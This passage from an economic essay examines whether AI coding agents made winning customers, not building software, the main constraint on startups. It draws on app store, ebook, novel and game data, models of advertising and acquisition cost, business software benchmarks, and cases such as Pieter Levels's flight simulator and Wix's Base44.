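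The cautious version is right, because a smaller share of a much larger cohort can still be more apps. The share of new iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number reaching ten ratings rose if cohorts grew by more than half (21/14 = 1.5). An early monthly cohort of 40,000 apps, based on the paper's counts, would include 8,400 with ten ratings, and a later cohort would need more than 60,000 apps to exceed that. If the early cohort had 50,000 apps, the top of the paper's range, the later one would need more than 75,000.

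If 14% of new apps still found an audience, 14,000 of the 100,000 released in April 2026 would have one. But the data end in May 2026, before April's apps had been out for three months, so the relevant cohorts are those from late 2025 and early 2026. Sensor Tower's growth rates give a narrower range for those cohorts. The table starts from 1,000 new apps, of which 210 reach ten ratings.

| Growth in new apps | Later cohort | Apps with ten ratings | Change | Success rate of the additional apps |
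|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (break-even) | 1,500 | 210 | None | 0% |
| 60% (December 2025) | 1,600 | 224 | +7% | 2% |
| 84% (first quarter of 2026) | 1,840 | 258 | +23% | 6% |
| 100% (first half of 2026) | 2,000 | 280 | +33% | 7% |

The number of apps with a modest audience therefore probably rose by between 7% and 23%. Because of rounding, the break-even growth rate could be anywhere from 41% to 59%, so a rise is likely but not certain at the lower growth rate. On Chrome, the share of new extensions that reached ten downloads fell from 82% to 69%, so 19% growth in new extensions was enough to raise the number that reached ten. New extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, although some of that growth came before 2025.

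Total use could stay flat despite a small increase of this kind. Suppose a month's new apps collect 1.5 million ratings, mostly for a few hits. Another 2,000 apps with 30 ratings each would add 60,000, or 4%, and the loss of a single hit could offset that. But the flat totals rule out a benefit anywhere near as large as the growth in apps.

These numbers do not prove that matching improved either. Some of the additional apps may be near-copies that took users from one another, and an app can get ten ratings from its developer's friends.

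### Weaker products or crowded discovery

The last column of the table shows that if apps of the kind people made before still succeed 21% of the time, only 2% to 7% of the additional ones do. In that case, the additional products are weak, and their makers lack skill or judgement. But the totals would be the same if new apps were as good as ever and each now had a 14% chance of succeeding, because more of them compete for the same places in search results and recommendations. Their makers would then lack distribution. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

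They add that the sample includes barely a year of data since agents appeared, which may be too short for products that improve through several rounds of feedback. Demand for AI products may also explain some of the new apps, as it does some of the new companies.

More detailed data would help, because the explanations lead to different expectations.

| What to measure | If products are weaker | If discovery is crowded |
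|---|---|---|
| New apps by developers who were already publishing before 2025 | Succeed as often as before | Succeed less often |
| How often the store shows each new app | About as often as before | Less often |
| Share of people who see an app's page and then install it and keep using it | Falls | Stays the same |
| Similar apps in crowded and quiet categories | Do about equally well | Do worse in crowded categories |

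App stores could also experiment by showing a random selection of new apps to more people. If those apps then gained and kept users as easily as new apps did in 2024, the problem was lack of exposure. If most people tried them once and left, the problem was the apps themselves.

Both explanations may be partly true, and weak products can cause crowding. If people try five new apps and find them all bad, they may stop trying new apps, including a good sixth one. The maker of the sixth app then has a distribution problem caused by other makers' lack of skill.

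### Three times as many ebooks

Studies of books come closer to separating these explanations, because researchers can check the text with AI-detection software and follow authors over time. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks. The number rose from about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The annual count rose from 1.29 million to 3.08 million, a factor of 2.4.

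The researchers measured use by the number of ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. In a separate set of books, ratings were a reasonable guide to sales, with a correlation of 0.6 about seven months after publication. The researchers tested 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books for AI text. Almost none of the books released before 2023 contained any, but 53% of those released in 2025 did. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month.

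Average use per book fell as releases grew, but the number of moderately popular books rose. In categories where releases grew faster, the top 200 new books each month were no more popular than before, but books further down the ranking were more popular.

Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate how this can happen with two bell curves. Before AI, there are 200,000 books whose appeal averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Afterwards there are a million, with an average of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. The 10,000th-best book moves from the edge of the top 5% to the edge of the top 1%, so its appeal rises from 1.64 to 1.83. Appeal does not rise among the very best books. The paper states that the 200th-best book improves as well, but with these numbers its appeal falls from 3.09 to 3.04.

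To estimate the benefit to readers, they used a standard model of choice in which the benefit is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

Here δ is the appeal of each book, Σ sums over all the books, and σ measures how alike they seem to readers, from 0 to almost 1. If each book has a small share of the market and most people buy none, multiplying the number of equally appealing books by n multiplies the benefit by about n^(1−σ). In 2025, AI books made the total number of books 2.1 times as large as it would have been without them. If they had been as appealing as the other books, they would have raised the benefit by about 50% at the paper's main value for σ, 0.443 (2.1^0.557 = 1.51).

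The actual estimate for 2025 is 7.2%, up from 0.4% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. With other values of σ, the 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. Readers therefore gained something from the new books, but far less than the number of books would suggest.

### Whether AI or the author explains the gap

AI books perform poorly mostly because of who writes them. In eight narrow categories where Reimers and Waldfogel could track authors, more than 40% of the books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. The less successful of these established authors used AI more. In 2025, books with AI text had 78% fewer ratings than books without it. The gap was only 29% when the same author published both kinds, so differences between authors explain well over half of the overall gap, and using AI explains the rest.

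Books without AI text attracted about as much use as before, and established authors published more books. If crowding were the main problem, use of books without AI text should have fallen, so this evidence favours weaker products as the explanation. However, if less successful authors move to AI, those who still write without it are stronger on average, and average use could hold steady even if each of them lost some use.

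The same pattern may well apply to apps, since many people who could not build one before 2025 had also never tested or marketed one. But nobody has published the equivalent comparison for developers.

### Novels that compete closely

A study of a narrower market gives more support to crowding. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They tested the full text of each novel for AI writing and obtained daily sales data from a large publisher. They left out titles with practically no sales, so the sample does not capture the full influx of books.

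Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue during pre-orders and the first 90 days. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, they also made up 31% of the novels newly entering the top 25 in each genre, ranked within the sample. One author name earned $1.7 million in a year, before Amazon's commission, from only eight such books.

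Chakrabarty and colleagues report that by early 2026 the number of books released had grown 38-fold, the number selling in a given quarter 19-fold, and quarterly revenue only 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the fall in revenue per book because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. All the books in the first quarter were new, while later quarters also include older ones.

A steady market would produce a similar pattern. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. By the 13th quarter, 13 times as many books are on sale as in the first, but revenue is only 2.2 times as high. Revenue per book has fallen by 83%, although new books earn as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

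Their comparison of books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 cohorts, launch revenue per book that sold at least one copy fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight. An influx of weak AI books could by itself lower the average for all books, but the average for books with no AI text would fall only if AI books took sales from them or something else reduced demand.

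Crowding is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling in 2025, which doesn't look like steady dilution. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that AI came last to the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre and was used least there, and that launch revenue in that genre rose by 35% for books without AI text. But this is only one genre, and a fashion for fantasy would also raise launch revenue.

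The researchers also found that books without AI text held 88% of top-25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Some of that difference is automatic, since a larger group will hold more places even if it doesn't harm the others. A more informative finding is that the lead of books without AI text was about 8 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow books at no extra charge. Subscribers risk only their time on an unknown author, as people do with a free app.

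The two book studies seem to disagree about whether books without AI suffered, but they measured different things. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated ratings over six years for all kinds of ebooks, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at early revenue for genre fiction. Authors can publish more books and attract as many readers per book in the long run while earning less at launch. Romances and thrillers are also closer substitutes for one another than most books are, so crowding should hurt their authors more. The same should be true for makers of near-identical apps.

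### What games add

The evidence from computer games is weaker. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports that yearly releases on Steam, the main store for PC games, rose from 9,654 in 2020 to over 20,000 in 2025. Only about 300 games earned more than $1 million, equal to at most 1.5% of the number released in 2025. Without a count of such games in 2020, this doesn't show that success has become rarer. Madanamootoo and Alla acknowledge that much of the growth may have causes other than AI, because free game-making software and a $100 listing fee had already opened the store to small teams.

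In a subsample of games whose makers disclosed using generative AI, the median share of positive reviews was 86%, about the same as for games in general. This is slight evidence that weaker products are not the main problem in this market. But reviewers had already chosen to buy the game, so their reviews are little guide to the quality of games that almost nobody tried. Another caveat is that Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools to game makers.

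### Software that businesses buy

Startups that sell to businesses are largely missing from this evidence. Demirer and colleagues note that their data exclude software for large organisations and tools that companies build for their own use. A supplier of scheduling software might earn $600,000 a year from 40 clinics that each pay $15,000. If it also offers a phone app that only the clinics' managers use, the app could easily have fewer than ten ratings and count as a failure.

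Business software also has less room for newcomers than apps and books do. Someone who enjoys a thriller may buy another one next week, so more books can lead to more sales. A company needs one payroll system and may keep it for ten years. A new supplier mostly has to wait until a customer is ready to switch, and fifty new suppliers would be waiting for the same few customers. Access to buyers is therefore more valuable to a business software supplier than to a novelist, even if every new product is good.

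Buyers of payroll software also take more care. They ask for demonstrations, speak to other customers and check security, which would expose many weak products before anyone bought them. If many more such products were launched, buyers would get more sales emails and meeting requests rather than end up with thousands of unused purchases. That could still harm a good startup if busy buyers stopped answering companies they didn't know.

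The evidence from app stores and books applies best to cheap software that one person can choose without asking anybody, such as a browser extension for recruiters or an invoicing app for freelancers. The novels are the closest comparison for markets where many startups sell nearly the same product, such as meeting note-taking tools. They are a poor guide to specialised systems that take years to build, because cheap AI tools have brought few new suppliers to those markets so far.

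A comparable test for business software would be to count how many new suppliers in each category win ten paying customers within a year, and to compare founders who had sold software before 2025 with newcomers. If experienced founders with good products now take longer to win ten customers, crowding is the more likely cause.

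## How the cost of winning customers rises with scale

Even a startup with a good product usually pays more to win each new customer than it paid for the one before. Copying the software costs almost nothing, so the building cost per customer falls as the company grows. A product that cost $100,000 to build works out to $1,000 per customer with 100 customers and $10 with 10,000. If coding agents cut the building cost to $25,000, the company saves $750 per customer with 100 customers and $7.50 with 10,000. Cheaper building therefore matters most while a company is small, and the cost of winning customers matters more as it grows.

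Each copy of the software costs a little, because the company has to run it and answer customers' questions. Companies that sell AI products also have to pay for the models those products use. But the median company built around AI spent only about 5% of its revenue on running models, according to High Alpha's *Startup Benchmarks Report* (2026), a survey of more than 500 startups by a firm that founds and funds software companies.

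### Adverts that reach the same people twice

The simplest reason for rising costs is repetition. Suppose a market has M people, and each advert costs c and lands on one of them at random. The first advert always reaches somebody new. Once the startup has reached half the market, half of its adverts land on people who have already seen one, so it needs two adverts on average to reach one more person. If it has reached a share n, it needs 1/(1−n) adverts, and the next person costs

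c/(1−n)

Adding up these costs from the first person onwards gives the total cost of reaching a share n:

cM × −ln(1−n)

| Share of the market reached | Cost of the next person | Average cost per person so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1c | 1.05c |
| 50% | 2c | 1.39c |
| 90% | 10c | 2.56c |
| 99% | 100c | 4.65c |

Butters (1977), in *Equilibrium Distributions of Sales and Advertising Prices*, used random adverts of this kind to study markets where buyers learn about sellers only from advertising. Arkolakis (2010), in *Market Penetration Costs and the New Consumers Margin in International Trade*, generalised the cost curve so that reaching the next person costs c/(1−n)^β. The cost stays constant if β is 0, and the adverts land at random if β is 1. Once 90% of the market has been reached (n = 0.9), reaching the next person costs 3.2c if β is 0.5 and 100c if β is 2.

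Arkolakis wanted to explain why so many exporters sell very little in each foreign country. In his model, a firm enters a country if it can profitably reach a single consumer there, and it stops expanding when reaching the next one would cost too much. The same reasoning could apply to the many new apps with tiny audiences, since some of their makers may have sensibly stopped after reaching the few people who were cheap to reach.

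The cost of winning a customer rises even if nobody sees an advert twice, because the keenest buyers sign up first. Suppose showing an advert costs $1 per person, and a platform shows it to the most promising people first. If 5% of the first thousand buy, 2% of the second thousand and 0.5% of the third, the cost per customer rises from $20 to $50 to $200. Compared with showing adverts at random, this targeting makes the first customers cheaper and the rise in cost steeper. Repetition may add to the cost, but platforms can limit how often one person sees an advert, and a second viewing might still persuade somebody who ignored the first.

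### Average and marginal cost

Average customer acquisition cost (CAC) conceals this rise. Consider a startup that has won 1,000 customers in three ways:

| Source | Customers | Cost per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' contacts | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Search adverts | 400 | $200 | $80,000 |
| Social media adverts | 500 | $600 | $300,000 |

The average cost of winning a customer is $385. If each customer brings a lifetime profit of $500 before that cost, the company makes an average of $115 per customer, or $115,000 in all. But it loses $100 on every customer from social media. Without those customers, it would have half as many and make a profit of $165,000.

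A startup should therefore compare marginal CAC with what a customer is worth. In the case of random adverts, let v be the profit it expects from each person it reaches, including those who don't buy. It should continue until c/(1−n) equals v, which means reaching a share of

n = 1 − c/v

If v is 4c, for example, it should reach 75% of the market. Its profit before the cost of creating the product is then

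M × [v − c − c·ln(v/c)]

which comes to 1.61c for each person in the market.

The creation cost does not appear in the rule for n, so cheaper building doesn't change how many people a given startup should reach, but it does make smaller markets worth entering. If c is $2 and v is $8, the profit is about $3.23 per person in the market, so a product that costs $100,000 to create needs a market of about 31,000 people, while one that costs $10,000 needs only about 3,100. Founders may respond by entering small markets that nobody served before, where they would compete with fewer advertisers.

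The formula also weakens the claim that distribution limits growth when the reach is something anyone can buy. A startup that already advertises the right amount gains nothing from spending another dollar, because that dollar only pays for itself. It gains from cheaper access to people or from a product that is worth more to them. With v at 4c, halving the cost of an advert raises profit from 1.61c to 2.46c per person, while doubling v raises it to 4.92c. Doubling v always leaves twice the profit that halving c does, though doubling what a product earns from each person may be far harder than halving the cost of adverts.

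### How new competitors raise the price of adverts

So far c has been fixed, but it rises when more companies want the same advertising space. Many platforms sell this space by auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each company's best strategy is to bid what the space is worth to it.

Suppose b companies bid, and the value of the space to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, the b values divide the range into b + 1 equal gaps. The highest value is then b/(b+1), and the expected price, which is the second-highest value, is

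(b−1)/(b+1)

| Bidders | Winner's value | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Increasing the number of bidders from four to nine raises the price by a third and halves the winner's gain. The platform receives an extra 0.2. Half of this comes out of the winner's gain, and half arises because the best of nine bidders can usually get more value from the space than the best of four. Each startup also wins less often, so its expected gain from entering one auction falls by more than half, from 0.05 to about 0.011.

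This assumes that newcomers can earn as much from a customer as existing companies can. If the five newcomers each value the ad space at between 0 and 0.5, half the range for existing companies, the price rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. Thousands of weak new apps would therefore hardly affect the price of adverts, but a few strong competitors could raise it a lot.

Advert prices have risen faster since coding agents spread. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that its average price per advert rose by 9% in 2025, although it showed 12% more adverts. In the first quarter of 2026, it charged 12% more per advert than a year earlier and showed 19% more adverts (Meta, 2026). The price rose by 12% again in the second quarter and by 14% in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). A larger supply would normally lower the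 price, so advertisers' demand must have grown even faster.

Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter, $12.8 billion more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). About half of that increase came from higher ad prices. But Meta's operating profit fell by 8% because its costs rose by 55%, with research and development accounting for more than half of the rise in costs.

These figures are weak evidence about startups, because most of Meta's revenue comes from other kinds of business and a higher advert price does not necessarily mean a higher cost per customer. If an advert costs 14% more and wins 14% more customers, each customer costs the same as before. EconoTimes reports that Meta credited AI with making its adverts more effective but did not specify how much of the growth came from it.

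### Channels that get cheaper with more customers

Referral is the clearest exception to rising costs. Suppose each customer sends five invitations and 10% of the recipients sign up. Each customer then brings in r = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 new ones, who bring in 0.25 more, and so on. One customer won through advertising eventually becomes

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1−r)

customers, or two in this case. If the first cost $300, the average cost is $150. Raising the share of people who accept from 10% to 16% raises r to 0.8, so one paid customer becomes five and the average falls to $60. A small improvement in a product people already like to share can therefore save more than a large improvement in its adverts. Paying for referrals reduces the saving only slightly. With r at 0.5 and a $20 reward for each successful invitation, the average is $160.

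Invitations also run out of new people. If everybody the startup reaches becomes a customer, and invitations land at random as adverts do, each customer brings in r(1−n) others. The next customer then costs

c/(1−n) − rc

Referral lowers the cost of winning the next customer, but that cost still rises with market share. When r is 0.5, referral cuts the cost from 1.11c to 0.61c at a 10% market share, but only from 10c to 9.5c at 90%.

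When r, the number of new customers each customer brings in, is above 1, a product can spread without advertising. If r starts at 1.5, it falls below 1 once a third of the market has joined, and in the simplest version of this model the spread stops at about 58% of the market. Few products keep r above 1 for long. But a founder whose users recruit other users, as PayPal's did, needs an existing audience less than the distribution argument implies.

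Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, lower the cost of winning a customer by raising the share of people who sign up. Suppose an advert for a messaging tool persuades 2% of the people who had not heard of it to sign up when a tenth of the market knows of it, 6% when half does and 10% when nine tenths does. If adverts are shown at random and win no customers among people who already know of the tool, a new customer costs 56c, 33c and 100c at these three stages, where c is the cost of showing the advert to one person. The cost rises again because most adverts now reach people who already know of the tool. A startup has to pay the high initial cost before it benefits from the fall, which is hard if it has little money, and a rival may already have reached the cheaper middle stage.

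A familiar brand works similarly, since people are more likely to try a product whose name they recognise. Search ranking works differently, because the company pays once for a page that keeps attracting visitors. If a guide to dental laboratory software costs $3,000 to write and brings in five customers a month, each customer has cost $50 after one year and about $17 after three. But people look at only the first few results, so if fifty startups each publish a good guide, most of the guides will get few readers.

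### Self-serve products and sales teams

With a self-serve product, customers sign up and pay without speaking to anyone. Large organisations more often buy through salespeople, who give demonstrations, answer security questions and negotiate contracts. If a salesperson costs $250,000 a year, including travel and support, and wins ten customers, each customer costs $25,000 to win. That is worth spending on a $60,000 contract but not on a $1,000 one, which was the problem with Thiel's convenience store software.

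Companies often measure how many months a customer takes to repay the cost of winning them:

payback = CAC / (monthly revenue × gross margin)

SaaSHero's *B2B SaaS GTM Performance Metrics and Revenue Benchmarks*, a marketing agency's summary of a 2026 survey, gives a median payback of 11 months for contracts under $5,000 a year and 22 months for those of $50,000 to $100,000. Assuming a gross margin of 80% (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service), a $4,000 contract costs about $2,900 to win and a $75,000 contract costs about $110,000. The larger customer pays about 19 times as much but costs about 37 times as much to win.

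Large customers can still be more profitable because they tend to stay longer. The cost of winning each dollar of new revenue also doesn't rise steadily with contract size. Benchmarkit's *2025 B2B SaaS Performance Metrics Benchmarks* (2025), an industry survey of business software companies, found that companies with contracts above $100,000 spent less on sales and marketing per dollar of new revenue than those with contracts of $10,000 to $100,000. This may be because customers in the middle range expect a salesperson but pay too little to cover one easily.

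The two methods also depend on building to different degrees. Users need to understand a self-serve product and see its value within minutes, so engineers and designers do much of the selling. Coding agents can help with that and make it easier to offer a product cheap enough to sell without salespeople. They help less with selling to a hospital that takes nine months to approve a new supplier.

### What business software companies spend

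Contracts vary so much in size that most surveys report a customer acquisition cost (CAC) ratio instead of a cost per customer. The ratio is the amount a company spends on sales and marketing for each dollar of new yearly revenue from new customers. *for Entrepreneurs* (2016), a blog for startup founders, reported a median of $1.13 before AI coding tools existed. KBCM's *2021 Private SaaS Company Survey* (2021) found $1.67 for 2020. Benchmarkit found $2.00 for 2024, up 14% in a year.

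The whole increase came before coding agents spread in 2025, so the cheaper development they made possible cannot explain it. AI autocomplete dates from 2022, but it had little effect on finished software. If these surveys are right, winning customers was already becoming more expensive, which fits the view that distribution was always the harder part.

But the surveys seem to use different formulas. KBCM appears to count only spending aimed at new customers, since it gives a separate figure of $0.63 for selling more to existing ones. Benchmarkit divides all sales and marketing spending by revenue from new customers, which gives a higher ratio. KBCM's other figures allow a rough conversion. At the median, its companies spent $1.20 on sales and marketing per dollar of all new revenue, and won about $25 from new customers for every $13 from existing ones. By Benchmarkit's formula, that would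 be $1.82 per dollar of revenue from new customers (1.20 × 38/25), so the increase between 2020 and 2024 would be about 10% rather than 20%.

Benchmarkit's 14% increase for 2024 has the same weakness. Existing customers' share of new revenue rose from 35% to 40% that year. Even if spending per dollar of new revenue had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the ratio by 8% (0.65/0.60). The survey also found that spending per dollar of all new revenue fell by about a tenth, which can't be true of the same typical company as the 14% increase. The two findings probably describe different groups, because 73 of the 583 participating companies answered one question and 43 answered the other. The survey is therefore poor evidence that new customers became harder to win in 2024.

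Newer figures appear to show the opposite. Rhomberg (2026), writing for a firm that sells finance software, summarises Benchmarkit's next survey, of 342 companies, in *SaaS got more efficient in 2025. It also got more fragile*. The median payback period fell from 18 months in 2024 to 16 in 2025, the year in which coding agents spread. If agents had made distribution scarcer, we might have expected the payback period to rise.

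However, the companies also spent a smaller share of revenue on sales and marketing, and their median growth fell from 26% to 20%. A company that stops buying its most expensive customers lowers its average cost even if no channel gets cheaper. In the earlier example, dropping social media adverts cuts average CAC from $385 to $170, although search adverts cost the same as before. Marginal CAC, which none of these surveys measures, may therefore have risen even though payback fell. Customers also became less valuable, since companies kept 84% of their existing revenue, down from 88%.

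The medians also seem unreliable because they are inconsistent with each other. At the 81% gross margin typical of subscriptions in Benchmarkit's survey, a CAC ratio of $2.00 implies a payback of about 30 months, but the reported payback for the same year was 18 months. Different companies answered the two questions, and they may have counted costs differently. The data also exclude companies that failed because they could not win customers.

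Founders worry more about selling than building. In High Alpha's 2026 survey, 67% named selling and marketing among their main concerns, while 32% named developing the product. About 70% named selling and marketing both at startups founded in 2022 or later and at older ones. Because both groups answered in the same year, this comparison doesn't show whether founders' concerns have shifted over time. Answers to the same question from 2021 would be more useful.

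High Alpha also found that, among startups with yearly revenue of $1 million to $5 million, median growth was 185% for those founded since 2022 and 32% for older ones. Part of this gap comes from grouping companies by revenue, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that newcomers can reach customers. A company founded in 2023 must have grown quickly to have revenue of $4 million by 2026, while one founded in 2012 may have taken ten years to get there. Startups that found no customers are not in this group.

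### How much growth comes from new customers

Academic studies have better data, though mostly about shops and consumer goods. Einav, Klenow and colleagues (2021), in *Customers and Retail Growth*, used Visa card payments in the United States from 2016 to 2019 to split each merchant's sales into three parts:

sales = customers × visits per customer × spending per visit

They took logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, and measured how much each part contributed to differences in sales. The number of customers accounted for about 80% of the differences in sales among physical shops and restaurants. If one shop sells ten times as much as another, it typically has about 6.3 times as many customers (10^0.8), and each spends about 1.6 times as much. For online sellers, the share was 70%.

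Following the same merchants over time gave a similar result. New customers often spend less than loyal ones, so counting customers can exaggerate how much growth new ones bring. Even after a generous correction for this, winning and losing customers accounted for 60% of the differences in sales growth.

*Concentration, Market Power, and Misallocation* (Afrouzi, Drenik and Kim, 2023) found much the same for makers of packaged goods. It combined purchases by about 55,000 American households a year with the accounts of 332 firms. About three quarters of the variation in market share came from differences in how many customers firms had. Firms that spent more on things other than production won more new customers, but did not sell more to each one. That spending includes research as well as advertising, so not all of it is distribution.

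A better product also wins more customers, and sales records don't show why people came, so we can't conclude that distribution explains 60% or 80% of success. In Einav and colleagues' own model, firms with better products spend more on reaching people because each person they reach is worth more to them, just as a higher v in the advertising rule above makes it worthwhile to reach a larger share of the market. Marketing therefore magnifies the effect of differences in quality. The model also implies slower growth for the whole economy, because some of the money spent on marketing would otherwise have gone into research.

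Afrouzi and colleagues also found that, after accounting for sales per customer, firms with more customers did not charge a larger markup over their costs. Markups were higher only where sales per customer were higher. This bears on lasting advantage because a larger customer base brought more sales but did not by itself bring more profit on each sale.

Business software may differ from both groups. One hospital can pay as much as a thousand small clinics, and existing customers supply 40% of new revenue in Benchmarkit's survey, so how much each customer spends probably matters more. Evidence on sales between businesses is thinner. In *Endogenous Production Networks and Firm Dynamics*, Aekka and Khanna (2024) used transaction records from a large Indian state and found that younger firms had fewer customers, lower sales and higher prices. Firms there seem to gain customers gradually, although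 older firms may have more customers simply because the weakest firms closed young.

An early lead in customers can last longer than the products alone would justify. Catovic's formula implies that a head start fades when popularity attracts new users only moderately, but it leaves out what firms do to defend their lead. In the *Concentration and Productivity* model, firms' spending to win and keep customers more than doubles the time an initial advantage takes to disappear.

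Customer relationships have also been getting longer. Azinovic-Yang, Kepler and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 9,500 company acquisitions from 2002 to 2024, in which buyers had to estimate how long the acquired customers would stay. The estimates rose substantially across industries, and longer relationships were associated with higher markups and fewer new firms. Longer relationships could also help explain why customers were becoming more expensive to win before coding agents existed. If companies change supplier every ten years instead of every five, half as many are choosing one in any year, so an advert is half as likely to reach somebody who is ready to buy. The cost of winning a customer would then double, even without new competitors. If software companies' retention keeps falling as it did in 2025, that would push the cost down, because more customers would be looking for a new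 supplier.

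## Who already has access to customers, and whether AI makes access cheaper

Founders with large followings, established companies and app store owners can already reach customers more cheaply than newcomers can. This access has helped them sell new software, but several products with far less reach have also done well. AI could reduce the advantage by making adverts and sales messages cheap for everybody. But if a startup's rivals all send more messages too, winning each customer may cost it as much as before.

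### A game that sold attention

In February 2025, Pieter Levels, a Dutch developer with more than 600,000 followers on X, made a browser-based flight simulator. He had never made a game before. He described what he wanted to the code editor Cursor and had a playable version in about three hours. Levels writes in *fly.pieter.com, my first vibecoded flight simulator* that the game reached "$1M ARR" (annual recurring revenue) in 17 days. Startups often calculate ARR by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

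According to dev.ua's *A Dutch developer created a primitive online game using AI*, 320,000 people had played the game by 12 March and Levels had sold $87,000 of advertising. The game had not earned a million dollars by then, and the claim is correct only if advertisers kept paying $87,000 a month for a year, which would total $1.04 million.

Companies supplied 99% of the game's revenue. *One Year of Vibe Coding* (vibecodehq, 2026) repeats a breakdown that Levels posted on the tenth day. Companies were paying $38,000 a month for 19 advertising blimps that floated through the game, while players had bought 12 fighter jets for a total of about $360. Levels had used a cheap piece of software to sell attention to advertisers.

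Much of that attention came from Levels's followers, and Elon Musk praised the game to his own 219 million. But Levels had launched other products to much the same audience and called this one "my first project ever to go up this fast", so his following can't be the whole explanation. People also shared the game as news about AI because it was one of the first made this way, and a later game could not be news for the same reason.

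### The game's later revenue and its imitators

The game's later earnings are unclear. vibecodehq gives $138,000 a month for November 2025, but Indie Hackers' *Photo AI by Pieter Levels* (2025) gives $132,000 to $138,000 for a different Levels product that month, so vibecodehq's figure probably belongs to that product. In *Learning from Pieter Levels*, jkevinxu (2025) puts the game at about $5,000 a month in late 2025, without citing a source. That would be a fall of 94%, but one blimp also cost roughly $5,000 a month, so this figure may be a mistake too.

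Many people copied the idea. Vibe Jam's *2025 Vibe Coding Game Jam* (2025) lists more than 1,000 entries in a contest that Levels held for games written mostly by AI. The next year's contest drew 945 entries, which Colyseus' *Vibe Jam 2026* (2026) describes as more polished. Among the imitators, vibecodehq gives revenue for only one, a shooting game that made $12,000 a month. Musk had promoted that game too.

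Indie Hackers' *How 5 vibe-coded AI games went viral* gives examples of success without a large following. Reagan Maconi had about 500 followers on X, but his post announcing his game received more than 1,500 likes. The article credits the games' quality first, since most AI-made games at the time were poor. One was a much better version of Levels's flight game.

However, the makers of these games advertised them in replies to popular posts, most often Levels's own, so they relied on his audience. One of them posted more than 20 times a day for about two weeks. The article also covered only games that had already attracted attention, and it counted a launch post with 100 likes as a success, which is a much lower bar than building a business. These cases show that a newcomer without an audience can get noticed by putting in a lot of time, but they don't show how often this happens.

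### How founders built their audiences

The blog essay *Meet the Wrap Pack* argues that a group of independent developers can sell one small product after another because each has an audience. Its best example is Tony Dinh, who made a better interface for ChatGPT. He bought the domain on 2 March 2023, launched on 6 March and made more than $22,000 in sales within a week. He says 99% of those sales came through Twitter. Dinh also had to be quick, because OpenAI had only just made it possible for developers to build such a product. The case predates coding agents, so it fits the view that distribution already decided many launches before they arrived.

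The essay's other main example is Marc Lou, whose ShipFast made $250,000 in its first five months. In August 2023 he had 35,000 followers and had already launched almost 20 projects, only ten of which had made any money. His following was not enough to sell everything he made, and he had gained it partly by making things. Such an audience is one of the slowly accumulated stocks that Dierickx and Cool described. Coding agents may help newcomers build an audience by letting them release more products for people to talk about, but many other newcomers can do the same.

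### Base44 before and after its sale

Base44, which lets people create apps by describing them, is stronger evidence that founders don't need an audience. Maor Shlomo started it alone, and eChai Ventures' *AI coding* reports that he reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue in three weeks. Wix, a website-building company, bought Base44 in 2025.

Wix then spent heavily on selling Base44. In November, Wix (2025) announced that Base44's market share had grown from low single digits to more than 10% since June, and that it was speeding up its marketing. *Story Stocks* (2025) reports that Wix's sales and marketing spending rose 23% in one quarter because of Base44.

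The increase was larger in the second quarter of 2026. According to Ynetnews' *Wix beats expectations as AI platform Base44 drives 15% revenue growth* (2026), sales and marketing spending rose 67% from a year earlier to $173.1 million, while research and development spending rose 6% to $104.7 million. Those are increases of about $69 million and $6 million. The figures cover all of Wix, and sales and marketing includes the cost of running AI for Base44's non-paying users. Still, Wix increased its spending on selling far more than on engineering, even though one person had been able to start Base44.

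Wix (2026) reported that Base44's ARR had reached $100 million by early 2026, and it was near $250 million in November. If the whole $69 million increase went to Base44 and stayed at that level for the roughly eight months in between, Wix spent about $185 million to add $150 million of yearly revenue, or $1.23 for each dollar added. This rough estimate is below the $2.00 Benchmarkit found at the typical software company, although the two measures differ because Base44's growth is net of customers who left.

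Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, puts more emphasis on referrals. On a call with investors, he called satisfied users who share their apps the biggest source of new users, in addition to marketing (Statementdog, *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, because customers won through adverts are worth more when they refer others.

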